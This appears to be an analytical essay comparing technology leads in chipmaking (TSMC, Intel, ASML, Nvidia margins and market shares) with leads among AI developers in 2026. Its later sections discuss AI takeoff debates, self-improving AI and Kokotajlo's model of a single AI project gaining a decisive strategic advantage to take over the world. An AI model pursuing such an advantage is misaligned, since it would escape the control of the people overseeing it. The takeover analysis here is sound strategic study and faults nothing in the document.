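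In models where the follower catches up, either copying costs the follower less than inventing costs the leader, or a new generation cancels most of the old advantage. The memory makers that Irwin and Klenow studied were close to this case. They could learn from many other firms, little of their experience carried over to the next generation, and new firms entered regularly. Advanced logic used to be more like this. Now only three firms are left, so each has less outside experience to learn from, and factories cost too much for new firms to enter easily.

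Intel needs outside customers for 14A because, to catch up with TSMC in cost as well as in technology, it would have to win a larger share of new orders than it has had of past ones. A better process would improve Intel's chips, but TSMC would still learn faster if it kept most of the orders.

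## What the leaders gained from being ahead

Winning most of the orders has made TSMC very profitable. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $46.7 billion, according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026), and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4%. Its density lead over Intel was then only about nine months. TSMC's margin was much lower at the end of 2018, when it led by about 31 months.

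### TSMC's margins, prices and market share

A gross margin m converts directly into a ratio of price to cost:

price ÷ production cost = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

In the third quarter of 2018, TSMC's gross margin was 47.4%, which means it charged 1.9 times what its products cost to make. Its margin is now 66.4%, so it charges about three times the cost.

| Quarter | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2014 | 50.5% | TSMC's result |
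| Q3 2017 | 49.9% | TSMC's result |
| Q3 2018 | 47.4% | TSMC's result |
| Q4 2019 | 48–50% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2020 | 51.5–53.5% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2021 | 51–53% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2022 | 59.5–61.5% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2023 | 51.5–53.5% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2024 | 57–59% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q4 2025 | 59–61% | TSMC's forecast |
| Q3 2026 | 66.4% | Nordqvist |

TSMC's profit margin was about the same in 2014, when Intel had the better transistors, as in the three years after TSMC passed Intel. The margin jumped only in 2022, about four years after TSMC took the lead. It fell when demand weakened, and rose again when companies began ordering AI chips faster than TSMC could make them. The technical lead left customers with no better supplier, but TSMC could not charge much more until there was also a shortage.

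TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but Khan and Mann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in 2020 that a 7 nm wafer sold for about $9,300 and a 5 nm wafer for about $17,000. Press reports put a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. At these prices, and given the density of each process, a transistor cost about 20% more at 5 nm than at 7 nm, and about the same at 2 nm as at 5 nm. Judging by these rough figures, which ignore yield, TSMC's customers now seem to pay for lower power and higher speed, and no longer get cheaper transistors.

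TSMC's share of the foundry market has grown more steadily than its margin. The research firm TrendForce put it at about 48% in early 2019, 61% at the end of 2023 and 67% a year later. It reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

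These shares cover old processes too, and at the leading edge TSMC has even less competition. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, gives second-quarter revenue of about $40.2 billion for TSMC and $3.26 billion for Samsung's foundry. If 70% of TSMC's revenue came from processes at 7 nm or finer, those processes brought in about $28 billion. The 70% is a cautious assumption, since they made up 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the next quarter. Even if all of Samsung's foundry revenue came from equally advanced processes, TSMC would have about 90% of the combined total. The calculation leaves out Intel, which makes chips mainly for itself, and SMIC's small output at 7 nm.

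Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019. This widely quoted figure excludes Intel's 10 nm process, which was slightly denser than TSMC's basic 7 nm process.

### Intel lost its technical lead years before it lost money

Intel's gross margin peaked at about 65% in 2010, close to TSMC's today. When TSMC took the lead in 2018, Intel still supplied nearly all the server processors that use x86, the instruction set that Intel and AMD share. AMD's gains are the best-known measure of what Intel lost, because AMD used TSMC's factories to compete with chips that Intel made in its own. The table combines Intel's annual results with Mercury Research's counts of processors shipped.

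| Year | Intel's revenue | Intel's gross margin | AMD's share of x86 server processors, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $62.8 billion | 62% | 0.8% |
| 2019 | $72.0 billion | 59% | 4.5% |
| 2021 | $79.0 billion | 55% | 10.7% |
| 2023 | $54.2 billion | 40% | 23.1% |

Intel's revenue kept growing for three years after it lost process leadership. AMD launched its first 7 nm server processors in mid-2019, but its server share rose by only 0.2 percentage points in the last quarter of that year, according to Tom's Hardware (2020). Intel's data-centre group took in $7.2 billion that quarter, while the AMD division that sold both server processors and games-console chips took in $465 million.

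People in the industry had expected AMD to start slowly. HotHardware's *AMD EPYC CPUs Grab 2 Percent Of 2018 Server Market* (2018) reports a forecast that AMD would reach 5% of the server market in 2019, which proved nearly right. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, also expected to lose some of the market, and *Intel CEO Bracing For EPYC Impact* reports that he aimed to keep AMD below 20%. AMD passed 20% about five years later.

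Large buyers are slow to switch processors partly because they have to test a new one with their own software before they rely on it. Tom's Hardware notes that office and government buyers of desktop computers stayed with Intel partly to avoid paying for such tests. AMD also needed several generations of good chips to convince customers that it would keep delivering them.

AMD has continued to gain even as Intel's factories have recovered. Its server share reached 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*). Its second-quarter share was 34.5%, but would have been 46.4% if Mercury had counted AMD chips used in networking and storage, as it does for Intel (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*). Servers that use Arm processors instead of the x86 processors made by AMD and Intel, many of them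 for AI, took more than 45% of server revenue by June 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*).

Not all of this was due to TSMC's process. AMD had already gone from 0.8% to 3.2% during 2018 with processors that GlobalFoundries made on an older process, so its designs were winning customers before it had a manufacturing advantage. The fall in Intel's revenue after 2021 also coincided with a slump in PC sales. TSMC's lead probably made AMD's gains larger and more lasting, but it is hard to say how much larger.

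### Losses, a government shareholding and a recovery

Intel began publishing separate results for its manufacturing arm in 2024. The arm lost $7.0 billion in 2023, $13.4 billion in 2024 and $10.3 billion in 2025. Most of its revenue comes from Intel's own product divisions, which pay it roughly what an outside foundry would charge, so the losses are roughly the amount by which the factories' costs exceeded the market price of their output. Profits from selling processors had hidden this gap until 2024, when Intel's gross margin fell to 33%. Intel reported a net loss of $18.8 billion that year, much of it from write-downs of equipment and other assets.

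In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. It paid with money that Intel was already due to receive: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make chips for the military. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its foundry business fell below 51%. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories, as some investors had wanted.

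Two weeks before the agreement, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in China, but Tan kept the job. Intel's lead had never given it power over the U.S. government, and the government gained a stake in the company because Intel had lost that lead.

Intel's sales have recovered strongly in 2026. They were 25% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, although the company was still losing money (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Martin says that Intel's data-centre business grew by 59% and that the company has signed ten long-term supply agreements, including one with Google. Intel grew because the whole market did, but AMD grew faster, and Intel's share of x86 processors for PCs and servers fell below 70% in the same quarter for the first time since 1995.

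In the third quarter, Intel's share rose for the first time in more than a year. On a wider count that includes games consoles, it went from 65.9% to 66.1%, because of desktop PCs. Such a small gain in a shrinking part of the market is little evidence of whether Intel's newest process is winning back customers.

### ASML earns less than its customers do

In the third quarter of 2026, ASML had a gross margin of 57.5% on record sales of €11.7 billion, according to Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). This is excellent for a maker of machinery, but nine percentage points below TSMC's, even though ASML has no competitor in EUV. TSMC's net profit that quarter was roughly four times ASML's.

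ASML's monopoly on EUV machines also took a long time to pay off. Nikon stopped developing them in about 2011, but in 2019, the first year that chipmakers used EUV in volume, ASML's gross margin was still about 45%. It passed 50% in 2021. The price of ASML's most advanced machine has more than tripled since 2010, to nearly $400 million, but the machines have also become far more expensive to build.

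ASML buys most of its parts from other companies, which limits the share of the price it can keep. It also has very few customers for EUV machines. A machine sells only if it makes chips more cheaply than the multi-patterning it replaces, so the savings set an upper limit on the price. TSMC's reluctance to buy High-NA machines for production shows that this limit matters even for a sole seller.

Demand is now so strong that ASML may gain more bargaining power. JRJ's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports that ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025, with a gross margin of about 56%. Some customers have already approached it about orders for 2029 and 2030. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that ASML is now the most valuable listed company in Europe.

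### Technical leads and commercial results

| | Technical lead | Commercial result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 4 years in new transistor types, 9 months in density at 14 nm | 99% of x86 server processors in 2017 and a 62% gross margin | Revenue peaked 3 years after the lead ended |
| TSMC | 31 months in density over Intel in 2018, 9 months in 2026 | 72.5% of the foundry market and a 66% gross margin in 2026 | Margin rose about 4 years after it took the lead |
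| ASML | No other maker of EUV machines | All EUV sales and a 57.5% gross margin in 2026 | Margin passed 50% about 10 years after Nikon stopped |

Commercial results didn't track the size of technical leads. Between 2018 and 2026, TSMC's density lead over Intel shrank, while TSMC's operating margin rose from under 40% to 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). The lead over Intel also doesn't explain TSMC's prices in most of those years, since few chip designers could have ordered from Intel. Their main alternative was Samsung, which often came close to TSMC in density but had low yields.

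Market share exaggerates the technical gap between foundries, as it did in lithography. A phone company that designs a chip for one process cannot easily split production between two foundries, so a foundry that is 10% better may get all the work. Market share also lags behind the technical gap, because designs take years to finish and buyers are slow to switch. Intel's revenue reached a record in 2021, after the company had already lost its process lead.

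### What the leaders could not do

TSMC sells its best process to any company that can pay and that governments allow it to supply, including its rivals. In 2024, Intel had TSMC make the main parts of some of its PC processors because TSMC's 3 nm process was better than anything in Intel's factories. Intel had lost the lead in manufacturing, but it could still pay to use the leader's process. Much of the benefit of TSMC's lead went to AMD, Apple and other customers.

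The leaders also depend on firms they don't control. TSMC cannot make its newest chips without ASML's machines, which ASML cannot build without mirrors from Zeiss. None of these companies could cut off the others without ruining its own business.

Having the world's best process did not protect TSMC from losing a major customer to government restrictions. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14% of its revenue. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department ruled that foreign factories needed an American licence to make chips designed by Huawei if they used American equipment or software, as every advanced factory does. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders at once and stopped shipping to it that September. Other companies took up the free capacity, and TSMC's revenue still grew by about 31% in dollars that year.

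### Who stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China

The Dutch government decided, under American pressure, whether ASML could send EUV machines to China. ASML needs a Dutch licence to do so because the machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with possible military uses. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered a machine in 2018, and the Dutch government granted the licence.

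American officials then tried to stop the sale. Reuters reported in January 2020 that they had first looked for a way to block it themselves. But US rules covered a foreign product sold to China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and ASML's machine was below that threshold. So they pressed the Dutch government, including when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. The licence had expired a few weeks before the visit. The Dutch government did not renew it, and ASML never shipped the machine.

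If ASML had kept its old promise to buy 55% of its EUV components from American suppliers, the United States could probably have blocked the sale without asking the Dutch.

ASML could do little about the decision, since shipping without a licence would have been a crime. It could apply again, lobby, and argue its case in public. As chief executive, Peter Wennink publicly warned that export controls would push China to develop its own machines. The controls later spread to ASML's better immersion machines, which have needed a Dutch licence since September 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence already granted for two immersion models.

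The ban on selling EUV machines to China did not hurt ASML much financially, because other customers bought all the EUV machines it could make. China kept buying ASML's older machines and accounted for more than a third of the company's sales in 2024, so ASML had little reason to risk a serious conflict with its own government.

### Power over a firm that a state does not own

The American government owns no shares in ASML or TSMC, but it has prevented both from serving some Chinese customers. It could do this because many companies depend on a few suppliers, and those suppliers depend on American technology or on friendly governments. Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the "chokepoint effect", in which a state with authority over a central point in a network can deny other countries access to it, whoever owns it and collects the profits.

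A government can block a company's sales much more easily than it can direct the company. The United States could stop TSMC from supplying Huawei by issuing a rule, but it had to offer subsidies and threaten tariffs to get TSMC to build factories in Arizona. It cannot order TSMC to raise its yields, or ASML to deliver more machines than its suppliers can support.

This power also depends on allies, and using it gives the target a reason to become less dependent. The United States could not block the EUV sale alone, and the Dutch government could have refused to help. Without EUV, SMIC used immersion machines and multi-patterning to make a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023, about five years after TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production. The ban had kept China well behind the frontier but had not stopped its progress. China also has chokepoints, above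 all in refining rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that would have affected chip equipment. It suspended most of these controls a month later, after an agreement with the United States.

According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says Chinese lithography companies are no threat because they have made little progress and lack motivation. The claim about motivation is hard to believe, since China cannot buy EUV machines at any price, and it fits poorly with Wennink's warning. The claim about slow progress is more plausible, given how long ASML itself needed.

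### What it costs to depend on one firm

A leading chipmaker can greatly influence its industry without trying to dominate anyone. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, argues that TSMC has held back the whole AI industry by investing cautiously. Its spending on factories and equipment fell in 2023 and 2024, while the companies that run large data centres sharply increased their own spending. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so those decisions led to the present chip shortage.

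TSMC had good reasons to be careful. Most of a foundry's costs come from factories and equipment, which it has to pay for whether or not customers place orders. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said he was "very nervous" about a plan to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and feared "a big disaster" if the demand proved false. But by building too little, TSMC passes the risk to its customers. If demand turns out to be high, they lose sales, which according to Stratechery could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars.

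TSMC's results since then support this reading fairly well. It spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, or 30% of its revenue, the bottom of its usual 30–50% range. Its spending has risen, but its revenue has risen faster. A firm that feared losing customers to a rival would probably have spent more.

China claims Taiwan and could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, without invading. Stratechery argues that if the United States alone had militarily decisive AI, built on chips from Taiwan, China would have a strong reason to destroy those factories. It therefore recommends letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC, so that China would lose from an attack too, while still banning sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This reverses the usual case for export controls on chips, since each successful denial would leave China with less to lose. The argument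 assumes that China's leaders would weigh the supply of chips heavily in a decision about war, which outsiders cannot know.

Customers could reduce both dangers by paying to make Intel or Samsung a real alternative, but this is a poor deal for any single customer. It would spend years adapting a chip to a process that might turn out worse than TSMC's, and any saving on manufacturing would be small compared with the price of the finished system. If the second foundry succeeded, customers that had risked nothing would also benefit from the extra capacity and the pressure on TSMC's prices.

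## What the case shows about leads among AI developers

Yudkowsky brought up TSMC and Intel almost in passing, in a September 2021 exchange with Christiano that was mainly about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that takeoff would be gradual. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone.

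### Two pictures of how AI will develop

Christiano's argument depends on investment. A field with few people in it can leap forward when a well-funded team arrives. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he explained AlphaGo this way. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and individuals and small groups had written most of the earlier Go programs. Christiano put spending on AI research in 2021 at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions by the time AI became extremely powerful. He thought the leading developers would by then have made all the easy improvements, so none of them could easily find a big one the others had missed. He allowed for exceptions, such as a newcomer that was improving faster than everyone else.

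A week later, in a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like "modern semiconductors", cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons. He called this a difference between "industry" and "innovation". New inventions usually start small and do little. By the time they matter to the world, many people are working on them and progress has become predictable.

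Yudkowsky's main answer was that AI need not develop like chipmaking. He cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the first nuclear reactor and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In his view, important advances often come from areas with too little funding for several teams to try the same thing. He thought the world could spend a trillion dollars on AI research while only one small group worked on the decisive approach.

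He then considered the case that best suited Christiano's view, in which everyone knows the route to powerful AI and following it is like following a chip roadmap. Even in chipmaking, he wrote, TSMC had "a bit of an unshared advantage", if he remembered correctly, and Intel had had one before that, although their competitors were investing billions.

The previous day, Yudkowsky had conceded that it is hard to make a chip with 50% better transistors than TSMC's. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead is hard when firms are investing hundreds of billions, but said it "could still happen". He added that nobody cares much about getting ahead of TSMC, because the payoff is tiny compared with the sums at stake in AI.

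### What the chip example establishes

The example refutes the claim that heavy investment by several competitors rules out a large lead. Christiano had already said that a firm could pull ahead, so this was not his claim. The example mainly counts against the view that having many rich AI developers is enough to keep them level.

Yudkowsky understated how large the leads were. If "50% better transistors" means 50% more transistors in the same area, TSMC's lead over Intel was larger than that at the end of 2018, when it had 2.4 times Intel's transistor density, and again in 2023.

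TSMC took the lead mostly because Intel stalled, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast depends on one AI developer speeding up enormously. His reasons for expecting that speedup come from other parts of his argument, mainly the possibility that AI will improve itself.

ASML is a better example of his broader point, because it ended up as the only firm in a crowded industry to make EUV machines. But researchers published their results and the work took about twenty years, so EUV was not developed secretly or suddenly.

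Christiano's remark about the payoff implies that if it is much larger in AI than in chipmaking, more firms will chase it and leads should be smaller. The AI boom has provided a rough test, because it has made leadership in chipmaking far more valuable than it was in 2021. No new firm has reached the leading edge since then, and TSMC's share of the foundry market has kept growing. Its density lead over Intel has shrunk only from 11 months at the end of 2020 to nine now, so the larger payoff has changed little so far. New processes and factories take years, though, so some of the competition the boom attracts may not have arrived yet.

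### Nvidia's markup

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed Nvidia, whose GPUs make up most of the chips used for AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that Google's own AI chips, TPUs, were a significant jump over GPUs. Christiano thought TPUs were about the same or slightly worse, but said that Nvidia sold GPUs at a tenfold markup because of its lead. Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep such a markup in the competitive world that Christiano described.

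Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much in the past because Nvidia had sold few GPUs, especially for uses other than games. He expected competitors to catch up, as he thought Google already had. He forecast that Nvidia's markup would shrink, that customers would eventually move away from GPUs and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He gave no date for most of this. He admitted losing the same bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose by 50% and Nvidia's by 70%.

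The forecast about the markup looks wrong so far. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier, while its revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. By the formula used above for TSMC, Nvidia charged 4.0 times what its products cost to make, compared with 3.8 times a year earlier.

The markup has not necessarily fallen from ten to four, because Christiano was talking about GPUs, whereas the company's margin covers everything it sells, including whole systems full of memory and other parts it has to buy. The margin may now fall a little. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the next quarter, or prices about 3.5 times cost. Rising costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for the next financial year, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's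 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Christiano had expected the markup to fall mainly because of competition, with the rising cost of silicon as a smaller factor.

Nvidia's margin therefore counts against the idea that a large and growing market quickly erodes a leader's advantage. It is weaker evidence about how much better Nvidia's chips are than its rivals', because when AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can charge a lot even if a rival's chips are nearly as good, as TSMC's margins also suggest.

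### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

Several rivals can all advance quickly while one of them keeps a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, set out a model of how this could happen. He accepted Christiano's picture of a "soft" takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw a 30% or greater chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world.

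In Kokotajlo's model, a project can lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which people had objected it would have to do. Each project makes discoveries, which it either publishes or keeps private. It can use its own private ideas and everyone's public ones. The project with the most private ideas therefore has the most ideas in total, even if others are making far more discoveries.

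Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 500 private ones and the follower 100. Each year, each project discovers one new idea for every ten it can use, and keeps its discoveries private. Meanwhile, other people's publications double the number of public ideas.

| Start of year | Public ideas | Leader can use | Follower can use | Gap in ideas | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
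| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 400 | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,650 | 2,210 | 440 | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4,915 | 4,431 | 484 | 1.3 months |

In the first year the leader discovers 150 ideas, while the rest of the world publishes 1,000. The gap between the leader and the follower still grows, from 400 ideas to 440 and then 484.

Kokotajlo then argued that a fairly short lead would be enough. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the combined armies of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.

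He also expected that a project could keep its lead that long. Leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology, because people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own. The project also would not have to sell its ideas to survive, since investors already supported AI companies that lost money for years.

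### The mistake he found

The last column of the table gives the time the follower needs, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present total, and it shows what was wrong with the argument. The gap in ideas grows, but the gap in time falls from 4.3 months to 1.3 because the follower is collecting ideas four times as fast by the third year.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused these two kinds of lead. He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great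 deal.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. His corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion from the original. The more widely research is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain a decisive advantage.

But he did not rule out a decisive advantage. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He also still thought, tentatively, that such an advantage was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, because spying and leaks might not keep up with the pace of research.

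A reader asked whether power depends on the gap in ideas rather than the gap in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. The answer affects how much the correction matters. In the table, the leader's total falls from 1.36 times the follower's to 1.11 times, so the lead also shrinks as a ratio. The leader gains only if power depends on the absolute number of private ideas, or if one of those ideas is worth more than all the rest, as the design of an atomic bomb might be.

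### How well chipmaking fits the model

Chipmakers keep some knowledge private, including the details of their processes, and share the rest. Each firm learns several times as much from its own production as from a competitor's. Machines from common suppliers such as ASML help every firm that buys them, like the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison.

However, the model cannot produce the change of leader, because a project with more ideas always advances faster and a follower with the same abilities never overtakes it. Intel had the world's most advanced process in late 2014, then took almost five years to move to the next one. A better model for chips would give each firm some chance of failing at every step, and a larger chance if it attempted more at once. The same probably applies to AI developers, who can also choose the wrong approach or spend months on a disappointing training run.

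Chipmaking illustrates the correction in reverse, because density now improves more slowly and the same ratio represents a longer time. A 1.3-fold advantage in density was a lead of nine months at the old pace, but it is a lead of 20 months if density doubles every 4.4 years.

### Why leads in AI could be shorter

An AI model is a computer file, and a thief who copied it could use it almost at once on suitable hardware. Stealing the plans for a chip factory helps far less, because the thief would still have to build the factory and raise its yield.

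Competitors can also copy without breaking in, and perhaps legally. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, so that the new model gains some of the same abilities. This requires only ordinary access to the better model. A chipmaker, by contrast, cannot improve its process much just by buying a rival's chips, although taking them apart reveals their dimensions.

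Staff moves may also matter more among AI developers. Kokotajlo wrote that AI progress comes largely from a few talented people talking face to face. He used this to argue that a coalition of weaker projects would struggle to share research, but it also means that one person changing jobs could take a lot of valuable knowledge with them. In memory chips, knowledge does not seem to have spread mainly through staff moves.

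All this is more relevant because ideas matter so much in AI. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had usually been too high. A competitor that learned the methods could therefore catch up with less hardware than outsiders had assumed.

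But a developer can also keep a method secret, so outsiders who judge developers by the data centres they can count could easily rank them wrongly. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and nobody can copy computing power. A rival needs chips and data centres, which take years to build and depend on TSMC and ASML.

### Why they could be longer or matter more

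AI can do AI research. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later and again three months after that. Computers help engineers design chips, but better chips have never sped up chipmaking nearly that much.

Faster research would not by itself lengthen a lead in time. If two developers follow the same accelerating path three months apart, the second remains three months behind. But the gap in their AIs' abilities would grow. With a three-month lead, the first developer's AI would be 1.2 times as capable as the second's if abilities double every year, 1.4 times if they double every six months, and twice if they double every three months.

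The leading AI developer could lengthen its lead by keeping its best model for its own researchers and selling a weaker one. If it sells its best model to everyone, rivals can use it to speed up their research too. Chipmakers have less freedom to hold back their best products because they need the sales to pay for the next factory.

Anthropic has already held a model back, though for a different reason. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited access to a few large technology companies because the model was so good at attacking software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says the limit was meant to reduce the risks of broad access. A chart of models on public sale would have left out Mythos Preview, whereas a chart of chips on sale would have included Intel's 10 nm process too early.

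Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt effect. In his exchange with Christiano, he compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each produces 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Two developers could be almost equal and still be on opposite sides of such a threshold.

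Christiano thought a sudden threshold in self-improvement unlikely, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is excellent at it. If a system can transform itself in a day, an earlier one should have been able to do so in a month, and its owner would have started then. Even if there is a threshold, a follower three months behind would cross it three months after the leader. The outcome would depend on how far the leader gets in those three months. Chipmaking has no similar threshold, so its history cannot settle this disagreement.

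### How large the gaps were in 2026

The gaps between AI developers are a few months, according to the best available measurements. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It matches each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was level with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

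Raschka's figures also put Anthropic's public lead over the next developer at no more than about three months on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, and the next developer must have scored at least as well as Kimi. Raschka points out that companies may have had better private models.

As with chips, the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developers released it on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed.

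Mythos Preview had a larger lead in one skill, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found the model to be a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

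The seven-month lead is measured against the trend, not against the second-best developer. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the same trend, so if the two models came out at about the same time, the lead over GPT-5.5 was roughly four months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had been about level with GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI could not show a similar jump in finding flaws. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use for the search. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

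To compare these gaps with the chip leads, one needs a doubling time for AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind, and the formula from the chip comparison then gives

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74,

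so the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The table applies the same doubling time to the other AI gaps. Its last column shows how long a chipmaker's lead would have to be to give the same ratio, if density doubles every two years.

| Gap | Months | Ratio | Equivalent chip lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public closed model over Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 13 months |
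| Closed over open models, Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 19 months |
| Best public closed model over Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 25 months |
| Mythos Preview over the trend in exploiting flaws | 7 | 2.4 | 31 months |
| Intel over TSMC, end of 2015 | 9 | 1.3 | 9 months |
| TSMC over Intel, end of 2018 | 31 | 2.4 | 31 months |

On this conversion, a seven-month lead in AI is equivalent to TSMC's largest lead over Intel. Even the three-month gap is larger, as a ratio, than Intel's nine-month lead at the end of 2015.

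These equivalents are only rough. Transistor density is a physical quantity, so doubling it means the same thing at any level, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful. The 5.5-month doubling time also comes from task lengths, whereas Raschka used a general index and Epoch AI used security tests. If models' ability to exploit security flaws improves at a different pace, the ratio for Mythos Preview is wrong. That ratio is very uncertain in any case, since a lead of 3 to 13 months gives a range of 1.5 to 5.1.

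Tests also go out of date. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark reflects what people wanted to measure when they created it. Once most models score close to the maximum, a test can't show which is better. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore looked closer in ability at first than they did on newer, harder tests.

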